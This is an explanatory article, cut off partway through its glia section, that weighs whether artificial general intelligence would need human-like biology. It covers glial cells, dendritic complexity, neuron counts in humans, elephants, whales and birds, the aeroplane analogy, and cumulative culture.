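# Would artificial general intelligence need human-like biology? Glia, brain structure and long childhoods

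## What do people mean when they say AGI would need human-like biology?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can do about the full range of cognitive work people can do. Some scientists, philosophers and commentators doubt that machines will reach it soon, or ever, because computers lack features of human biology such as glial cells, the elaborate branches of neurons, and a childhood that lasts many years. Others reply that a machine can do a brain's work by different means, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers.

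Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores machines from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in 2025 fell short because their abilities were uneven. They did well on knowledge but badly on long-term memory storage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard because human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

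People therefore disagree about whether present systems are AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or was imminent, with its new model Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser asked several AI researchers about the term and got very different answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models (systems trained to predict text), because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact and would learn from far less text. The choice of definition affects the biological arguments. By Bach's standard, a machine that did all human cognitive work but consumed vast amounts of data and power would still fall short, so whatever makes brains efficient becomes part of the definition. If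 AGI means doing the work, inefficiency matters only when it prevents the machine from doing that work.

### Neurons, artificial neurons and glia

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and can send its own. Its inputs arrive mostly on branches called dendrites, and some push the cell towards firing while others hold it back. In the textbook account, the cell body adds up these inputs, and if the total passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. At the end of the axon is a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. There the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and act on the next cell. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, a capacity neuroscientists call plasticity. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the software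 research company Galois, gives the human brain an estimated 86 billion neurons, with more than 150 trillion synapses in the cortex alone.

The artificial neuron began as a simplified description of the real one. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, a proposal that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) presents as the accidental foundation of artificial intelligence. The modern version takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function:

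y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. If both inputs are 1, the total is 0.5 and the unit outputs 0.5. If the first input drops to 0, the total is −1.5 and the unit outputs 0.

A network consists of many such units in layers, and training sets the weights. Engineers run examples through the network, measure its errors, and use a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how much each weight contributed to them. They then adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process many times. In the Simons Foundation's *Biological Brains Inspire a New Building Block for Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Dmitri Chklovskii calls the 1943 model "very primitive" and sees no evidence that brains use backpropagation in its standard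 form. The textbook neuron is also too simple. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) reports on research suggesting that dendrites do some of the computing before any signal reaches the cell body.

Glia are the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. The main types are astrocytes, whose fine branches wrap around synapses and blood vessels; oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres with a sheath called myelin; and microglia, the brain's immune cells. Estimates range from one glial cell for every five neurons to ten for every neuron, according to *Characterizing Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Astrocyte-Like Units* (2025). Biologists long regarded glia as support cells, but many researchers now suspect that astrocytes take part in learning and memory. A single astrocyte can connect to thousands of synapses, according to *Astrocyte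 Biocomputing* (2026).

A human brain does most of its growing after birth. Through childhood and into early adulthood, it forms and removes large numbers of synapses and wraps more of its fibres in myelin as the person gains experience. Biologists call a slowing of development neoteny when it makes juvenile features last longer than in related species. Standard artificial networks have no glia and no comparable childhood. Engineers fix the layout, training sets the weights, and in most systems the weights then stay fixed during use.

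### Three claims about what machines lack

People who cite these differences against AGI may be claiming any of three things.

The necessity claim is that a machine cannot be generally intelligent without a given biological feature or a close copy of it. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland makes such a claim about growing up in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He revives an argument by Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers have "no body, no childhood and no cultural practice" and so could not acquire intelligence. On this view, much human knowledge is tacit. A cyclist, for example, learns to balance by riding and cannot state the rule she follows. Fjelland adds that people learn what causes what by intervening in the world, which computers cannot do because they are not in it. He concludes that unless computers grow up and belong to a culture, they "will never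 acquire human-like intelligence".

Part of Fjelland's evidence is a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot of the time, which dismissed a question about shaking hands as dumb and then could not explain why. One chatbot's failings are weak evidence that AGI is impossible in principle, and much more capable systems have appeared since. Fjelland also grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, handled a kind of tacit knowledge, but he replies that Go belongs to an idealised world rather than the one people live in. His case therefore depends on the philosophical premise that understanding requires living among people and things.

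Murat Atilgan (2025) sets a far stricter requirement in the self-published paper *The Biological Prerequisite for Artificial General Intelligence*, which allows only two routes to AGI: a two-way connection between computers and living neural tissue, or a complete replica of the human neural system "at biological fidelity". The paper reports no experiment and is included here as an example of the strongest form of the claim that AGI needs human-like biology.

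Other sceptics accept that a machine could do what the brain does, but argue that it would need far more computing power, data or time than people usually assume. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Tim Dettmers (2015) made this argument against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast human-level machines by about 2030. Kurzweil's method, as Dettmers describes it, is to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which neurons fire. With Dettmers's own conservative figures of 10 trillion synapses and 200 spikes per second, that gives 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dettmers also counted the processing inside dendrites and arrived at 10²¹ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, a measure of computing power), about 500,000 times as much. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. *Comments on The Singularity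 Is Nowhere Near* disputes his estimate of the computing power needed.

A milder version comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that perhaps "human neurons do more compute than we think". If they do, and if that matters, he said, "things might be more difficult". He did not estimate how much more they might do. In the same answer, he took the human ability to learn quickly as proof that such learning is possible, not as evidence that it requires human biology.

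The ceiling claim is that machines without the feature can become capable, but only up to some limit. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog post whose writer disclaims expertise in AI engineering, comes close to this claim. It argues that an introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms, and that modern AI mostly exploits one of them, the synaptic connection. If intelligence depends on more than synapses, "AI progress may stall". The post does not specify the limit exactly, but it suggests that a network unable to rewire itself may be incapable of the creative leaps that research needs. That suggestion is useful because results can contradict it, which would be impossible if the limit were left entirely unspecified.

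*The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) maintains that certain brain mechanisms, including regulation by astrocytes, "cannot be easily captured" by several standard kinds of network. This is a claim about difficulty, though a reader might take it for a limit on what those networks can do.

A single generally intelligent machine without glia would refute the claim that glia are necessary, however much electricity it used. But if it used far more energy than a person doing the same work, it might support the claim that general intelligence takes more resources without them.

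### From human evolution to machines

All three claims draw a conclusion about machines from facts about biology, and that step needs its own argument. People often reason that if a feature is more elaborate or lasts longer in humans than in other animals, it probably helped humans surpass them, and they conclude that a machine needs it too. But even a sound comparison shows only that the feature improved a brain that already had the other features of a primate brain, in a body that had to find food and fit through a birth canal.

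Myelin, for example, insulates nerve fibres, which greatly benefits a large brain because bare fibres carry signals slowly. Electronic circuits carry signals much faster than any nerve fibre, so a chip would have no use for myelin even if it had been decisive in human evolution. A biological feature matters to machines only if it does something that general intelligence requires and engineers have no good way of getting the same result by other means.

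In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) gives reasons to expect brains to contain much that machines could do without. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, so natural selection favours intricate ways of saving energy that an engineer with a bigger computer can skip. A longer childhood would provide more experience but also more time to be killed by a predator or an accident, so selection favours built-in instincts. Some of the brain's complexity may keep an animal's behaviour directed at reproduction without adding to its abilities.

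Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid progress in AI, concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI is far off. An observation should change someone's mind only to the extent that it was more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose an intricate brain was 95% likely if AGI is easy to build and 99% likely if it is hard. Somebody who started at even odds should then move only to odds of 99 to 95 in favour of "hard", a probability of about 51%. This argument works against appeals to complexity in general but has less force against a specific feature with a known function. Kokotajlo accepts that a sceptic can make a good argument by showing that such a feature is probably necessary and that engineers will not reproduce it soon. His example of a promising candidate is data efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner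 needs to reach a given level of skill.

The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so it is a reasonable place to look for requirements. Much depends on whether researchers describe those requirements as functions or as physical structures. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) treats the human brain as one evolved solution among possible others, and recommends adopting what it computes but not its particular machinery. *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) argues that AGI needs the kind of memory provided by the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, but explicitly does not require the brain's physical architecture. Such a requirement may be demanding, but it leaves engineers free to meet it in silicon.

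### What the aeroplane proves

The standard reply to biological arguments is that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Kokotajlo develops this reply in detail in an essay. A friend who read a draft objected that if glial cells and processes inside neurons matter, nobody knows how to include them in artificial networks. Kokotajlo rewrote the objection as a doubter in the 1800s might have made it about birds, replacing glia with air seeping through feathers. Engineers never had to solve that problem to build aeroplanes. He also had an assistant collect figures on historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight.

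The case of flight shows that a feature can be vital to an animal but unnecessary for the task, so another route can exist. It does not show that anyone has found such a route to general intelligence, or that existing networks are on it. Kokotajlo remarks that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have worked even with an engine a hundred times stronger. He calls the precedent weak evidence and would like to know whether flight is typical of inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Another difference favours the sceptics, because everyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground, but researchers cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived.

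*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* recounts that the Wright brothers spent a long time studying birds and helped to work out simple models of lift, which they tested in wind tunnels. They kept the wing but left out the feathers and the flapping. The analogy doesn't settle whether glia, dendrites and childhood are essential to intelligence, as the wing is to flight, or dispensable, as feathers are. Only evidence about each of them can settle that.

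Opponents sometimes reverse the analogy. *The modern phlogiston*, an article in The Conversation, argues that a computer model of a brain would lack the real thing, just as someone who "flies" from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator steps out in Melbourne. The strength of this objection depends on what the real thing is. A simulated flight doesn't take anyone anywhere, but a simulated calculation still gives a correct sum, and a proof or a translation is just as useful when a computer produces it.

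### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence, in the sense that matters for AGI, is what a system can do. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Many arguments about biology concern only consciousness. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) examines biological naturalism, the view that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system. It opens with the observation that AI is rapidly acquiring language, memory, attention and other cognitive abilities, which a person can accept while also holding that view. Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu, the guest in The Transmitter's *Modern AI is simply no match for the complexity likely required*, likewise argues that today's AI is almost certainly not conscious. His argument, which rests on the brain's many scales of activity and its dependence on living material, is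 not a prediction of what AI will be able to do.

Atilgan's paper treats consciousness as a defining property of cognition and holds that whether a system is thinking depends on its process, whatever its output. No achievement by a computer could then count as AGI, but this conclusion follows from the definition alone, without any evidence from neuroscience. If AGI instead means doing the cognitive work that people do, a machine that did all of it without being conscious would qualify. Consciousness would then matter only if some of that work required it, and a sceptic who thinks so has to say which part.

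## Are human brains built differently, or are they just bigger?

Some neuroscientists attribute human intelligence to the number of neurons in the human brain, while others think each human neuron can do more than the neurons of other animals. If human ancestors became more intelligent mainly by growing more of the neurons that other primates have, the human case gives little reason to think that general intelligence needs a special biological ingredient. If each human neuron does far more computation, a machine has to do that computation some other way, and estimates that treat a neuron as a simple adding device will understate the computing power required. A third explanation is that people learn much of what they can do from other people, in which case human achievements are a poor guide to how unusual human brains are.

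### Counting neurons

Neurons lie much closer together in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count from one spot can't reliably be scaled up to the whole brain. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoid this problem by dissolving brain tissue in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are spread evenly, then count the nuclei in a few small samples. A stain that binds to the nuclei of neurons distinguishes them from the nuclei of other cells.

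The average human brain has 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, most of them glia, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and reasoning depend. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. These figures are uncertain. The same review compares three studies of the human cortex whose averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons, and each study found that some people had at least twice as many as others.

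Herculano-Houzel's main conclusion is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, summarising her work, explains that different groups of mammals follow different rules as their brains grow, and that primates pack more neurons into the same volume. A primate can therefore gain neurons without its brain becoming impossibly large. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a paper from her group, checks the human brain against the primate rules. The human brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons, and the expected volume of cortex for its number of cortical neurons. Its ratio of cortical neurons to neurons elsewhere is not the highest among primates. It stands out only in its total number of neurons, which is about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan. The paper suggests that human ancestors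 may have overcome an energy limit that still constrains the other great apes.

Two brains can follow the same rules for cell numbers and still have different wiring. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the human cortex is about as large as expected for a primate, but it also cites Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century measurements of the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning. In those measurements, the region takes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. These shares don't show that humans departed from the primate trend, because a region can take up a larger share of the cortex as the whole brain grows.

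Wack (2026) argues more directly against the view that human brains are just bigger. He sorts mammals into four levels of intelligence (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, the group that includes whales and dolphins) and proposes that each has a different architecture for sending feedback through the brain. His most specific evidence concerns ion channels, the pores that let charged particles cross a neuron's membrane. Of ten mammalian species studied, nine fit one rule for the density of these channels, but human neurons have fewer than the rule predicts. Wack thinks this saves energy for long-distance connections. The difference in human neurons is real, but the four levels are a theoretical proposal, and he offers no experiment to test them.

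### Elephants, whales and birds

The total number of neurons cannot by itself explain why people are more intelligent than elephants. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's unusual demands for sensing and movement. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. The scale explanation therefore survives if it is about neurons in the cortex. Narrowing it this way is reasonable given what the cortex does, but was necessary only to account for the elephant.

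Whales are a harder case for the scale explanation. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex. They counted cells in thin slices of tissue under a microscope, a technique that had given an average of 21 billion for humans. If the whale figure is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce human abilities. Defenders of the scale explanation can reply that a whale has no hands and cannot make fire, so nobody knows what its brain could do in a different body. That may be true, but it would mean that what an animal achieves depends on more than brain size and neuron count.

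Crows and parrots can do a great deal with small brains. *Bird brains* cites a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, which found that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain than mammals have. The outer part of a bird's forebrain, called the pallium, corresponds to the mammalian cortex. The study counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium of a raven and 1.9 billion in that of a blue-and-yellow macaw. A macaque monkey has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, in a brain several times as heavy as the macaw's. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while the ratio in mammals is only 0.26.

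These numbers fit the birds' behaviour reasonably well. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey which found that bird species with more neurons in the pallium innovate more. But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens performed about as well as great apes on tests adapted from work with apes, although great apes have several times as many cortical neurons. Either neuron numbers are a loose guide to intelligence, or the tests miss much of what apes can do.

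Crows and apes share a kind of problem-solving, although their brains are arranged differently. The mammalian cortex has layers, while the avian pallium groups its neurons in dense clusters, so a layered cortex is not necessary for this kind of problem-solving. *NSF Workshop Report* notes, however, that parts of the pallium have some layers and columns, and that the circuits for cognition resemble those of mammals in several ways. Pyramidal neurons, the large branching cells that do most of the long-distance signalling in the mammalian cortex, are not necessary either. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* reports that birds have none, and argues that they would therefore need more neurons to carry out the same computations. If that is right, an animal can make up for simpler neurons by having more of them, and a machine might do the same.

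### How complex is one neuron?

A real dendrite can do more than add up its inputs. Many of its synapses have NMDA receptors, proteins that let in much more current when the voltage around them has already risen. When several neighbouring synapses are active at nearly the same time, they amplify one another, and the cell responds more strongly than it would to the same number of signals spread across its branches.

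Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much this adds. They used a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model divides the dendrites into short segments and calculates the voltage in each. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated neuron and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict, from the same inputs, whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond. The larger the network needed for an accurate prediction, the more complex they judged the neuron to be.

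The researchers first tried the method on the textbook kind of neuron, which a single artificial unit could imitate. The rat neuron required seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in all. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the complexity came from those receptors. The version published in 2021 gave a range of five to eight layers, according to *Paper of the month* (2021) from ELSC, the brain-research centre where the team works.

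Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound, because a much smaller network might exist that their training had failed to find. People often leave this out when they repeat the result as "one neuron equals a deep network", or as a thousand artificial neurons. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) described a smaller model with a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, much as voltages and chemical concentrations fade in a cell. One version matched the same simulated rat neuron with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had used about 10 million. Most of the apparent complexity therefore came from using an unsuitable kind of network. Some of it was real, because the new model still needed between 10 and 20 memories, and its imitation became much worse when Spieler and colleagues simplified the way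 it combined inputs.

A neuron also cannot learn everything that the 896-unit network imitating it can. Engineers can adjust every weight in the network's seven layers, but a neuron learns mainly by changing its synapses, which correspond only to the first layer. Beniaguev and colleagues treat the deeper layers as fixed because those layers describe how that type of cell works.

### Human neurons against rat neurons

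*What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, used a related method to compare species, which none of the earlier work did. The final version appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. The team built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from three-dimensional reconstructions of real cells, three per species from each of four levels of the cortex (layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6). They gave each model synapses based on measurements from its own species.

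Each model received random input at one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse per micrometre of dendrite. The researchers adjusted the input rates so that every cell fired about once a second, and ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each. The earlier study had enlarged the network until it succeeded. This one used a network of the same size for every cell, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it predicted each one. Cells that the network predicted badly got high scores.

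The score starts from a standard measure of prediction called the AUC (area under the curve). Pick at random one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not. The AUC is the probability that the network gives the higher chance of firing to the millisecond with the spike. The researchers converted it into a Functional Complexity Index, which simplifies to:

FCI = ½ × log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC))

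An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human neurons averaged 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. The two groups do not overlap in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data the team released with the published paper. The lowest human score is 0.315 and the highest rat score is 0.251.

The index makes the gap look larger than the AUC does. The averages convert back to an AUC of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells, and the network scored above 0.99 on every cell of either species. But spikes are rare, so small differences in AUC matter. In a second with one spike and 999 silent milliseconds, the network would on average rank about six of the silent ones above the spike for a human cell, and about three for a rat cell. The scores depend on the network chosen as the imitator, so they don't show that a human neuron does twice as much computing, but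 the ranking of the cells stayed nearly the same when the researchers tried networks of other depths.

To find the source of the difference, Aizenbud and colleagues swapped synapses between the species. When all 24 cells had rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, so the shape of the dendrites accounts for some of the gap. Human synapses raised the scores of both human and rat cells. They pass more current than rat synapses, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Either change alone had only a small effect, but combining them had a large one. The steeper response in human synapses is not settled, and the paper cites a study with conflicting results.

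The researchers also measured 58 features of each cell's dendrites. Total surface area was the best single predictor and accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%, and the best set of four features reached 88%. They report that 23 features explain all of the variation, but this is uninformative because 23 features and a constant can fit any 24 numbers exactly. Surface area may also have predicted the scores simply because cells with more dendrite received more synapses in these simulations, which gave the network more inputs to process.

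The most complex neurons were also in different layers in humans and rats. Layer 5 cells scored higher than those in layers 2 and 3 in rats, while in humans the cells in layers 2 and 3 scored higher than those in layers 4 and 5. Layers 2 and 3 are unusually thick in humans, so the human cortex may have expanded most in the layers with its most complex neurons.

Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, reconstructed layers 2 and 3 of the mouse and human cortex on a computer and compared the connections. The human network had more and larger groups of neurons in which every member connects to every other. This surprised them because human pyramidal neurons are farther apart. They attribute the result to the shape of the dendrites, which in human cells are denser around the cell body, because neither the number nor the size of the neurons explained it. Human dendrites also total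 about 11.6 millimetres per cell, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*.

### Does the complexity do useful work?

The Hebrew University's press release on AlphaGalileo, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, presented the 2026 comparison as a possible explanation of language, mathematics and invention. It said human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", though the study compared humans only with rats. Humans and rats have evolved separately for tens of millions of years and differ in body size, lifespan and much else. To find out what separates people from chimpanzees, researchers would have to score chimpanzee neurons, and Aizenbud and colleagues list other primates among the species still to study. If ape neurons score about as high as human ones, neuron complexity may help explain why primates are cleverer than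 rats, but it won't explain why humans are cleverer than apes.

Elephants would be a good test too. Their cortex has a third as many neurons as the human cortex in twice the volume, so each cell has about six times as much room. If elephant neurons fill that room with larger dendrites, they might well score higher than human neurons on an index that rises with dendritic area. Single-cell complexity would then have the same problem as total neuron count, which also ranks elephants above humans.

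The human and rat models also had no voltage-sensitive sodium or calcium channels in their dendrites, because few reliable measurements exist for human cells. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) lists this omission among the study's limitations. Without these channels, the models could be less complex than real human neurons. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, noted a similar limitation of the earlier rat study, which compares one model with another because nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs.

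A neuron can also be hard to imitate without being useful, since a cell that responded to its inputs in an intricate but pointless way would get a high score. Another experiment would have to show that a neuron can use its dendrites to solve a problem. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint released in June, reports one. It introduces a method called TwinProp for training a simulated neuron. The researchers first train a deep network to copy the neuron millisecond by millisecond. They then use backpropagation through the copy to calculate how each synapse should change its strength or its place on the dendrites, and apply those settings to the detailed model of the neuron.

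With these settings, a single simulated layer 5 neuron classified images and sounds with high accuracy, and did much better than the textbook neuron. It also solved problems that a simple adding unit with a single threshold cannot, such as exclusive-or, in which the cell must fire only when exactly one of two inputs is active. If either input alone can make such a unit fire, both together will make it fire too. In a harder version, the cell must determine whether an odd number of its ten inputs are active. When the researchers removed the dendrites' nonlinear responses or collapsed their branching structure, performance dropped sharply. In *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with a much simpler model, which performed better on new examples than a simple adding unit did.

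TwinProp is good evidence that dendrites can do useful computation, but the neuron it trained was a rat's. Rats have these cells and do not do mathematics, so the result cannot explain what is special about people. The method also uses backpropagation to find the right settings, and the experiment does not show that living synapses could reach them through their own learning rules.

It also doesn't show that neurons in a working brain behave this way. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) used recordings from living animals to model each neuron as a single artificial unit, which adds up weighted inputs from other recorded neurons and converts the total into a probability of firing. This simple model accounted for more than 90% of the variability in a typical neuron's activity in a recording of 1,485 cells from the mouse hippocampus, 91% in the mouse visual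 cortex and 62% in a roundworm. If neurons often performed something like exclusive-or, such models should fail, because no input on its own predicts the output.

Lynn's result contradicts the simulations less than it seems to. He did not know which neurons were connected, and used as inputs the recorded cells that best predicted the one he was modelling. When a third neuron drives two others, one of them can predict the other well whatever their dendrites are doing. His hippocampal data also divide time into 30-millisecond steps, whereas the networks that imitated rat and human cells had to predict spikes to the nearest millisecond. Still, of the evidence here, only his comes from active brains, and it gives a reason to doubt that neurons constantly use every ability that random stimulation can reveal. ELSC's *In the Spotlight* likewise leaves it to future work to determine which of these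 abilities the brain uses.

In each of the imitation studies, a network of ordinary artificial units learned to reproduce the simulated neuron closely. The complexity of neurons is therefore weak evidence that a machine needs biological parts. It is better evidence that matching a brain takes more computation than the number of synapses suggests. How much more depends heavily on which network does the imitating, as the drop from 10 million adjustable numbers to 8,000 shows.

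### What people learn from one another

All these comparisons are attempts to find something in the brain that matches the large gap between what humans and other animals can do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that much of the gap comes instead from cumulative culture. People copy skills from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, so that after many generations a community knows how to do things no individual could have worked out alone.

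Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who became stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour, but did not know how to prepare it safely. They ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had normal human brains and a strong motive to find a solution, but they lacked the recipe that the Yandruwandha had learned from earlier generations.

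Skills can also disappear while brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in north-western Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until other Inuit arrived about forty years later and taught them again. Judging the group's brains by its technology would have wrongly suggested that they had suddenly got worse.

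Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tried to compare humans and apes before culture had most of its effect on the humans. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better on social problems, especially learning a solution by watching someone else. This fits Henrich's view that humans differ from apes mainly in how well they learn from others. But many of the apes were adults, while the children's brains still had years of development left, so similar scores at that age do not show that mature human and ape brains have equal ability.

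Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up in human homes do not learn to speak or read. Some difference in the brain must account for that, perhaps in the number of neurons, their wiring or the strength of the urge to imitate. But this difference may be smaller than the gap in achievement. A modest improvement in copying could let knowledge build up over generations instead of being lost, and after thousands of years the results would look like the work of a far superior brain. Anyone who credits each human brain with everything that people have learned from their ancestors will therefore overestimate how much better than an ape's brain a machine must be to do human work.

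## Do glia process information or only support neurons?

The comparisons between species so far covered neurons but not glia. Some glial functions keep neurons alive and supplied with fuel, which a computer doesn't need. Glia may also regulate circuits, making neurons more or less active depending on what has been happening to the animal. The boldest proposal is that glia carry detailed content, as neurons do when their spike patterns distinguish one face or word from another. If that were true, a perfect map of a person's neurons would leave out some of what the person knows.

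### What each type of glial cell does

Vasile, Dossi and Rouach (2017), in *Human astrocytes*, cite a study that classed 75% of glia in the human cortex as oligodendrocytes, 20% as astrocytes and 5% as microglia. They also cite a study of rhesus monkeys that found more astrocytes than oligodendrocytes, so these shares are uncertain.

Astrocytes touch most synapses, up to 90% in the mouse cortex according to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*. They absorb the potassium that neurons release when they fire, which would otherwise build up and make the neurons fire too easily. They also clear away glutamate, the transmitter at most synapses that excite other neurons, before it can linger and make one signal run into the next. *ASTROGLIA* describes how astrocytes take up glutamate within milliseconds of its release, convert it to the related molecule glutamine,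 and pass that back to the neuron for reuse.

Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, an insulating sheath that speeds up signals. In a bare fibre, each stretch of membrane has to regenerate the spike in turn, but in a myelinated fibre the spike in effect jumps between short gaps in the sheath. A thin bare fibre carries signals at roughly 1 metre per second and a well-insulated one at 10 or more. A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain without myelin, and 10 or less with it.

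Microglia fight infection, clear up dead cells and remove some of the surplus synapses in a developing brain. They also restrain neurons' activity. Badimon and colleagues (2020), in *Negative feedback control of neuronal activity by microglia*, found that mice without microglia were prone to seizures. But Elmore and colleagues (2014), in *Colony-stimulating factor 1 receptor signaling is necessary for microglia viability*, used a drug to eliminate about 99% of the microglia in adult mice and found no abnormality in the animals' behaviour or cognition. This is good evidence that an adult mouse can manage ordinary tasks without microglia, but it doesn't show how much they matter while the brain is still growing.

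### The proposed signalling loop

Astrocytes do not fire spikes. Their signals are rises in the concentration of calcium inside the cell. *Novel astrocyte targets* traces the discovery to the 1990s, when researchers put glutamate on astrocytes in a dish and saw calcium rise in single cells and then spread to their neighbours in a wave. Later experiments on slices of brain found similar rises when neurons released their own transmitters. From these findings researchers put together a loop:

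1. A neuron releases a transmitter, and some of it reaches receptors on a nearby astrocyte.
2. The receptors cause the astrocyte to make a small messenger molecule called IP3.
3. IP3 opens channels in the astrocyte's internal calcium stores, and calcium pours into the cell.
4. The calcium makes the astrocyte release substances such as glutamate or ATP, or changes how quickly it clears potassium and transmitters from its surroundings.
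5. Nearby synapses become stronger or weaker as a result.

The loop is slow compared with neurons. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and its signal crosses a synapse within a few more. Stobart and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical circuit activity evokes rapid astrocyte calcium signals on a similar timescale to neurons*, recorded neurons and astrocytes while moving the whiskers of awake mice. The fastest astrocyte responses came about 120 milliseconds after the neurons' responses, and others took seconds. The effects on synapses and behaviour can take even longer.

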